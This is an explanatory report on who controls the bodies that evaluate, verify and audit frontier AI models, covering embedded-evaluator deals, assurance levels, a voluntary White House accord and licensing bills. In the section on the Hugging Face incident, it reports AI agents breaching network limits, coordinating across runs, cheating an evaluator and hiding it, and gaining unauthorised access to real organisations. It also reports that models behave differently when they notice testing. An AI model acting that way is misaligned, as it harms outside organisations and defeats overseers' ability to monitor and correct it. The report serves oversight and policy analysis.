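# Who controls the bodies that register, verify and audit shared frontier AI models, and in what order control is handed over

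## What these bodies do, and what it means to control one

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current technology. A handful of companies train them, and most of the information an outsider would need to judge their safety (how the training went, what the internal tests found, who approved the release) stays inside those companies. A small field of non-profit testing groups, government institutes and a few consultancies has formed to examine the models from outside. Developers, governments, other states and the public all now claim some say over these bodies, and they disagree about who should have it and who should get it first.

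A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. A company trains a model that ministries in three countries, A, B and C, use to process benefit claims. Two outside bodies examine the model: a non-profit testing group under contract with the company, and a public institute that belongs to country A's government. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar real arrangement, in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both examine OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements. OpenAI reports that the American centre found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another attack into an exploit that worked about half the time.

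### Registering, evaluating, verifying, auditing

Registration means entering a model, a developer or an auditor in an official list, along with stated facts and duties. If country B keeps such a list, the company files an entry stating who trained the model, which version the ministry runs, and whom the company must notify after an accident. Nobody has tested anything at this point, so the entry could be false.

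*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the other three activities. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a model, or of the organisation that runs it. The testing group is evaluating when it tries to get the model to write working attack code. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as the company's claim that the ministries use the same version that the group tested. An audit is broader: a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Most audits include some evaluation and some verification.

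An audit also has to cover how a model was developed. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that an attack on the training data can leave no perceptible trace in the final model, so an auditor who sees only the final model cannot rule one out.

Companies can also audit themselves. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that an internal audit department reports to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which is more than most outsiders get. Brundage and colleagues still consider such a department too close to the company to give credible assurance on its own. The difficulty for the ministry in country C is that the department reports to a board the ministry does not control.

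### Two meanings of "shared"

Several parties can share a model by building or owning it together. A model is also shared in a looser sense when one firm builds and owns it but others depend on it and claim a right to check it, and nobody accepts a single party as the sole judge. The ministries' model is shared only in this looser sense.

No jointly owned frontier model had come to public notice by late 2026, though a secret one would be hard to detect from outside. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer could be a non-profit or a government, but that for-profit companies are the most common kind. Joint ownership would matter because co-owners could write their rights into a founding agreement before training begins. Ministries that use a company's model come in when the company already holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Without anyone's permission, they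 can only stop using the product.

### What counts as control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as an effective capacity held by identifiable people and institutions. They must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use this capacity when they should have. Under this definition, neither an off switch nor the ability to warn, audit or publish a report amounts to control by itself. The paper distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor or halt the system, from institutional control, which is whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should halt.

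They then observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with no structure to connect them. In the example, the company builds the model, and the testing group and the institute check it. Each government can stop its own ministry from using the model, but none of the ministries can stop the company's next training run. This is a definition supported by an argument, not a finding, and they concede that none of the theories they draw on establishes that their remedies would work. It does make clear why anyone would fight over a checking body, which stands between the people who build and whoever might stop them.

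Control of the body consists of five powers: to appoint and remove its people, to pay it, to grant it access, to decide what it publishes, and to act on what it finds. Whoever holds just one of these powers can control a body that is formally independent.

Control can come through appointments. If the contract lets the company approve each member of the testing group's team, the company may never have to reject anybody, because the group will learn to propose people the company will accept. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI has this right in many cases over the outside assessors it announced in November 2026. The public institute has the same weakness if a minister in country A can dismiss its director, because countries B and C are then relying on a body that A controls.

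AI companies can also gain influence over evaluators by paying them or giving them other benefits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, says that it takes no payment from AI companies. But it also disclosed, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Whether such incentives change what auditors report is an empirical question, and there has been more time to study it in other industries.

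Even if the testing group is beyond reproach on both counts, the company can still give it too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, says it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before the public release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. On this account, the short access reduced the evidence behind SecureBio's conclusions without anyone at OpenAI having to tell it what to conclude.

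Access to people also matters. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's new assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

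Control over publication can be partial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo Research, another evaluator, announced for its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers know of the refusal. But a ministry in country C that received a report on these terms might read a conclusion without being able to see the evidence for it.

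The power to act also matters. The testing group might have a free choice of staff, independent money, full access and the right to publish everything, and its report could still go unread on the company's website. Even a body with formal powers may not use them fully. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. It never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

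### Deciding alone and blocking alone

A party has unilateral control if it can decide by itself what the body does or what happens to the model. It has blocking power, or a veto, if it can by itself prevent a decision the others want. People often confuse the two. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, before which every station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. Every station therefore has a veto, but none can launch the rocket by itself.

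If the three governments run the institute together under a threshold rule, any k of the n parties can take a decision, where n is 3. Blocking a decision takes n − k + 1 refusals. If k is 1, any government can decide alone, and only all three together can block. If k is 2, a government needs a partner either to decide or to block. If k is 3, all three must agree, so any one can block.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the governments don't reach a decision. If all three must approve a model before it goes into service, the most cautious government can keep it out. But if the model is already running and all three must agree to suspend it, the least cautious government can keep it running. The company may not need a vote, because if it controls access, it can prevent the finding on which the governments would have voted.

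### What an audit can and cannot establish

Audits differ enormously in how much confidence they can support, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to mark the difference. More than forty people contributed to their paper, several of them from evaluation groups that would stand to get the work, so their enthusiasm for auditing calls for some caution. They are nonetheless frank about what each level misses.

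| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of the model, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Undisclosed systems; capabilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, staff interviews, decision records | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
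| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

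The authors very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, a million dollars or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for higher levels. They count METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the first audits to reach AAL-1. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

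An AAL-1 audit could show the ministries that several weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, but not that the company has no other, less restrained version. At AAL-1 and AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, and even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade", for uses such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China. If country C suspects that the company and country A have a private agreement, it therefore needs an AAL-4 audit, which nobody could yet perform when the paper appeared.

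An audit can also describe what it examined accurately but give a misleading picture of the company as a whole. The group might approve the company's flagship model while country B's ministry runs a customised version with weaker safeguards. The company might loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the auditors leave. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined, and strong protections on the public product do little good if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly secured server. According to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and findings about a company's governance slowest.

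More access would not fix all of this, because the tests themselves are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, summed up the situation as "a mess" and said that each step from a single model to a system of several agents adds more sources of variance.

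Models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested, and may adjust their behaviour accordingly. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe they are unobserved. On 30 September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI (systems that pursue ends their developers did not intend) are degrading.

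None of them concludes that testing is useless. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce still ranks evaluations among the industry's best evidence on safety, and Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to serve a very long-term goal. But while a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability by drawing it out, a test that finds none may just have been poor or too short.

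### Why the question became urgent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the findings of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. The panel found that, from May onwards, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations had bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, they built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

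OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Even with full access to the systems, they took about two months to assess it properly. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

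OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on site, at first for two days and eventually for six. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. METR had begun work at Anthropic on those terms by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging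 Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues looked for a laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything, and found none.

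## The view that developers should bring in evaluators themselves

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators into their companies, which no law required them to do. Defenders of this approach, mainly the two companies and some of the evaluators they work with, rarely present it as a permanent solution. They see a contract between a developer and an evaluator it chooses as the best available way to begin.

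### The case for contracts

The most obvious advantage of this approach is speed. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI development, and committed Anthropic to that step without waiting for anyone else. Six days later the company named its first evaluator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge, and OpenAI signed with four evaluators about nine weeks later, which is faster than most statutes go from proposal to signature.

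An evaluator may not start work as soon as a developer names it, though. Anthropic said at the time that many details were still undecided, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce set a start date in early December for the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that commented on one developer's proposed framework for AI policy, suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster than building a field of private assessors from scratch, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover. It suggests that a government-run assessment could also be more independent.

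The stronger argument for bringing evaluators in is that it gives them access to more than the finished model. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might run without authorisation inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model and how its staff respond to worrying signs. An evaluator who receives only the finished model learns very little about those procedures.

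Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same case from the developer's side. Evaluators with "access comparable to an employee's" can observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and speak directly to the people involved. All of this evidence is stored on the developer's computers or known to its employees, so at present outsiders can see it only if the developer agrees. A law could compel developers to give this access, as laws do for banks. The argument is therefore about what is possible now and doesn't settle who should decide later.

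Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, would leave still more to the companies. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him as saying that a company without confidence in its product shouldn't release it. But withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent it from causing harm before release, as when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face.

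According to CNA, AI companies also worry that an evaluator working inside one lab could carry proprietary information to a rival. This is plausible, since METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can settle by contract who comes in, which devices they use and what they can take out. Without these assurances, it would probably show outsiders less.

The remaining argument is that practice has to come before standards. Anthropic says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. OpenAI responded similarly to critics of its own programme, telling NPR, in a story republished by Boise State Public Radio, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators and share what it learns so that the industry can establish best practices. This argument is partly reasonable,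 because it's hard to write a good rule about what an evaluator must see until a few evaluators have gone in and found out what they were missing. But the field already has the AEF-1 standard, against which Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm with about 799,000 staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its people will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, assess the models' alignment, and red-team them, which means attacking them as an adversary would.

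Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says its investment is for building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture says its own is for AI safety, which could include much besides evaluation. Accenture also gave investors the standard warning that expectations are not guarantees.

For now Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants the state or a pooled fund to pay in the long run, as it proposed in June. It also reports that Anthropic was talking to non-profits, including METR, about pilots that the non-profits would fund themselves. Under the deal, Accenture can also evaluate other developers, and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

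Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's fees more easily than a small testing group could. But it also sells services built on Anthropic's product. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group with a practice dedicated to Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. A damning evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, whatever Anthropic pays for the evaluation.

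### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

Developers had shown outsiders unreleased models before. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each participant a private report, then wrote the public report after the participants had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

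The pilot at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, had similar terms. It was separate from the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The two researchers saw internal code and documentation and could talk to some of the technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which, they said, "never left the premises".

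OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the researchers had finished. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators in some earlier exercises could independently disclose such redactions, but METR and Redwood could not, so readers of the summary can't tell what OpenAI removed. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

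Protecting secrets can justify the escort, the devices, and the redaction of details that would help an attacker. It is harder to see why it would justify not disclosing that details were redacted.

### OpenAI's four agreements of November

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November differ a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually exact account of one. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. They will work with a few models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

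Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can request further access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

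Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models. It takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also go directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

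The restriction on internal-only models conflicts with the main reason for embedding evaluators. Apollo argued that some of the most severe risks arise in models that the public hasn't seen yet. If Transluce finds something alarming in such a model, the committee will hear of it, but a government whose ministries rely on OpenAI's products will not. Informing the committee is still better than leaving the finding with the team under review.

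Apollo's own agreement with OpenAI is for a larger exercise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will have access to relevant code, datasets and training results, and can query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that this access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information could be unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI selects them.

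Those permitted reasons are broad. Almost anything a developer wants to withhold touches on security or intellectual property, and Apollo would find it hard to prove that the developer was really trying to avoid embarrassment. Apollo's protection is what it calls meta-transparency, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It says its two reports will list the questions it could not assess.

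METR has agreed to examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. METR can sample checkpoints and records of the model's behaviour, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. They had agreed only preliminarily on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October.

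Goodfire's agreement looks least like an audit. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's own platform to analyse models from the inside during training and help OpenAI debug them. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this seems a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence to some degree, but helping a company fix its training is a different job from telling outsiders whether the fixes worked.

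### Who holds which power

The table shows who holds each of the five powers that make up control of a checking body in the six arrangements. "Developer" means the company under evaluation decides, "evaluator" means the outside group decides, and "shared" means each can limit the other. The developer chose the outside organisation in every case, so the appointment column shows who chooses the individuals that organisation sends.

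| Arrangement | Appointing | Paying | Granting access | Publishing | Acting on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Unclear | Developer | Developer, which promises access like an employee's | Unclear | Developer |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (summer) | Unclear | METR takes no payment from AI companies; Redwood unclear | Developer | Developer: a summary only, with redactions the evaluators cannot disclose | Developer, with fixes the evaluators have not verified |
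| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Developer, though it may not withhold material merely for being unfavourable | Shared: own conclusions, restricted evidence | Developer |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Developer | Unclear, though Goodfire plans to publish some findings | Developer |
| METR at OpenAI (November) | Unclear | Evaluator: METR takes no payment from AI companies | Shared: OpenAI sets the limits, METR the priorities within them | Unclear | Developer |
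| Transluce at OpenAI | Shared: Transluce proposes, OpenAI approves | Evaluator, except for computing costs, devices and workspace | Developer | Shared for released models; developer for internal-only ones | Developer, after a report to a board committee |

As the last column shows, the announced terms let no evaluator delay a training run or a release. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company, and Transluce can tell a committee of the board. Developers have conceded the most on payment, which costs them nothing when the evaluator is willing to work unpaid.

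There is some evidence that practice improves the terms evaluators get. METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions, but said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. By November, without any legislation, Apollo and Transluce had both secured the right to say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. But this is a single improvement over one autumn, and OpenAI could leave it out of the next contract.

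### The auditor clause of the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the one document that commits several developers at once to outside checks. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the signing, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Under the auditor clause, each company commits to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. In an announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says it has "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls".

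Nobody can enforce the clause, because the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report *"Robust Internal Control"* (2026). A company that ignored the clause would break a public promise, but a court could not order it to admit an auditor based on the accord alone. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. That person could persuade, complain or threaten action under other laws, but could not penalize a company under the accord itself.

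Without an enforcer, each company also judges for itself whether it has complied. OpenAI said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. However, he noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September. He thinks this suggests that the company may be retreating to the weaker promise, though he hopes he is wrong.

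The contracts with evaluators are somewhat firmer, since either party can normally sue if the other breaks them. But where a contract leaves further access to OpenAI's discretion, OpenAI can refuse it without breaking the contract. The people who depend on the model aren't parties to these contracts.

### How far the pilots fall short of the pledge

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. METR had written in October that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI lists source code among the things assessors may receive, but offers them only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use.

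Limits on talking to employees may matter as much as limits on data. Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She said interviews help an outsider find blind spots. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Such an employee would have to make any complaint about OpenAI's safety work with the company's knowledge, which would presumably deter some from complaining.

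Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims". OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details.

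Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor, giving them very different amounts of time and access. (Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.) OpenAI says access depends on what each evaluation needs. That would explain why Goodfire and Transluce saw different material, but it less easily explains the difference in who may speak to staff, because almost any evaluator would benefit from that.

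One of the assessors confirms the shortfall, and whether it is temporary will depend on the terms OpenAI offers in 2027. Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening when, as he puts it, no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but according to ITPro, political pressure forced the company to act. If ITPro is right, the arrangements are less voluntary than they look and might not outlast the pressure.

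### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

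Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three warned that the company's communication about the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

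OpenAI gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that the company also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI did not say publicly what else was involved.

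An outsider can't settle this. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it could not disclose without making the breach worse, or it may have used a loose policy against people it found troublesome. Mowshowitz observes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believe the researchers, but he attributes this to the company's track record, which is weak evidence about what these three people did.

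The two accounts agree that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the matter. An employee deciding how frankly to talk to an embedded assessor now has to take that into account, whoever is right about the rest. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing what its staff may tell evaluators. The list of approved employees may even help, because people on it know they have permission to talk. But by his own description of his job, Korbak had permission too, and it did not protect him.

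Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. About five weeks after he wrote this, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR, though its scope was narrower than METR had asked for.

### Karpf's objection to an industry that polices itself

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not be designing its own supervision, so better terms would not satisfy him. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere and that embedded evaluators may be a good idea. But Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposals, and Karpf expects the company to revise its commitments whenever they get in its way.

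Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that they are backed by large fines. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

Salaries are another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If embedded evaluators earn similar pay from people who have invested in Anthropic, they are not independent. If they earn a fifth as much for doing the same work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for a job there, or else the better-paid staff will outmatch them. The argument applies most strongly to small non-profits. A consultant at Accenture has other careers open, but Accenture's business selling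 Claude is still a problem.

Karpf compares Amodei's plan to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's false accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. He concludes that without government enforcement, industry captures its monitors. The example doesn't quite fit that conclusion, because American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, and the audit failed anyway. Enron had chosen and paid the auditor. If anything, the case is evidence against letting a company do so, and a law that only required developers to hire an auditor would still allow it.

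Anthropic partly concedes the point about money, since it says it wants state or pooled funding in the long run. It can also point to evidence that invited evaluators can publish uncomfortable findings about their hosts. In November METR published a report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its own models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. It is less clear whether an evaluator could publish such findings if its host strongly objected, because the public record of these arrangements does not yet include a case where the host did.

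## The view that the state should license private verifiers or supervise an industry body

Anthropic or OpenAI can end an outside evaluator's access by declining to renew a contract. Under one proposed remedy, private organizations would still do the testing, but the government would decide which ones may do it and require developers to be tested. Supporters disagree about whether the testers should be competing verifiers or a single industry-funded body.

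### Regulatory markets

The idea of competing verifiers, or "regulatory markets", owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of the idea, outlines how it would work.

The government first chooses a safety outcome, for instance that no model may give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It then licenses private organisations to design their own tests, and holds them responsible for the outcome. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these organisations, which compete for the business. If an organisation keeps approving models that miss the outcome, the government can withdraw its licence, and its clients have to switch to another organisation.

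Supporters of this arrangement argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date. They say private verifiers work more closely with the technology, and that competition gives verifiers a reason to improve their methods.

Competition between verifiers helps only if it rewards good testing. Developers are the customers, and they may well prefer a verifier that is quick, cheap and easy to satisfy. A verifier therefore has to fear losing its licence more than losing a client.

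### How Fathom turned the idea into the IVO

The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version that he calls "private governance" and likens to bank supervision. Fathom, a policy non-profit, turned his proposal into model legislation. According to CNBC (2026), Fathom introduced its framework for independent verification organisations, or IVOs, in June 2025.

In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licensed organisations verify whether AI systems meet them, so the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate parties. Hadfield's proposal requires developers to buy oversight, but in Fathom's basic model they opt in because a certificate brings them public trust and a better position in court. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that Fathom wants certification to create a rebuttable presumption of a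 heightened standard of care. A court would assume that a certified company had been careful unless the person suing it proved otherwise.

Fathom now thinks this voluntary system is right only for ordinary harms to people and property. It would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. This is a large concession because catastrophic risks are the main reason for checking frontier models.

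Fathom is an advocate that has been involved in the legislation. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that it helped draft language for the federal bill, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the Californian one. Fathom does not appear to profit from either bill. It states in *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs.

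Two smaller states acted first. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of this approach, and in May Connecticut authorised a pilot with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make verification compulsory nationwide for the biggest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in July 2026 after circulating a discussion draft in June.

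The bill requires two kinds of outside check. A "large" frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. It must hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own published safety framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

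A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant submits a plan covering its tests, methods, staff qualifications and how it would get a developer to correct faults. The Under Secretary can license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The developer then chooses which licensed IVO to hire. The bill leaves the detailed rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

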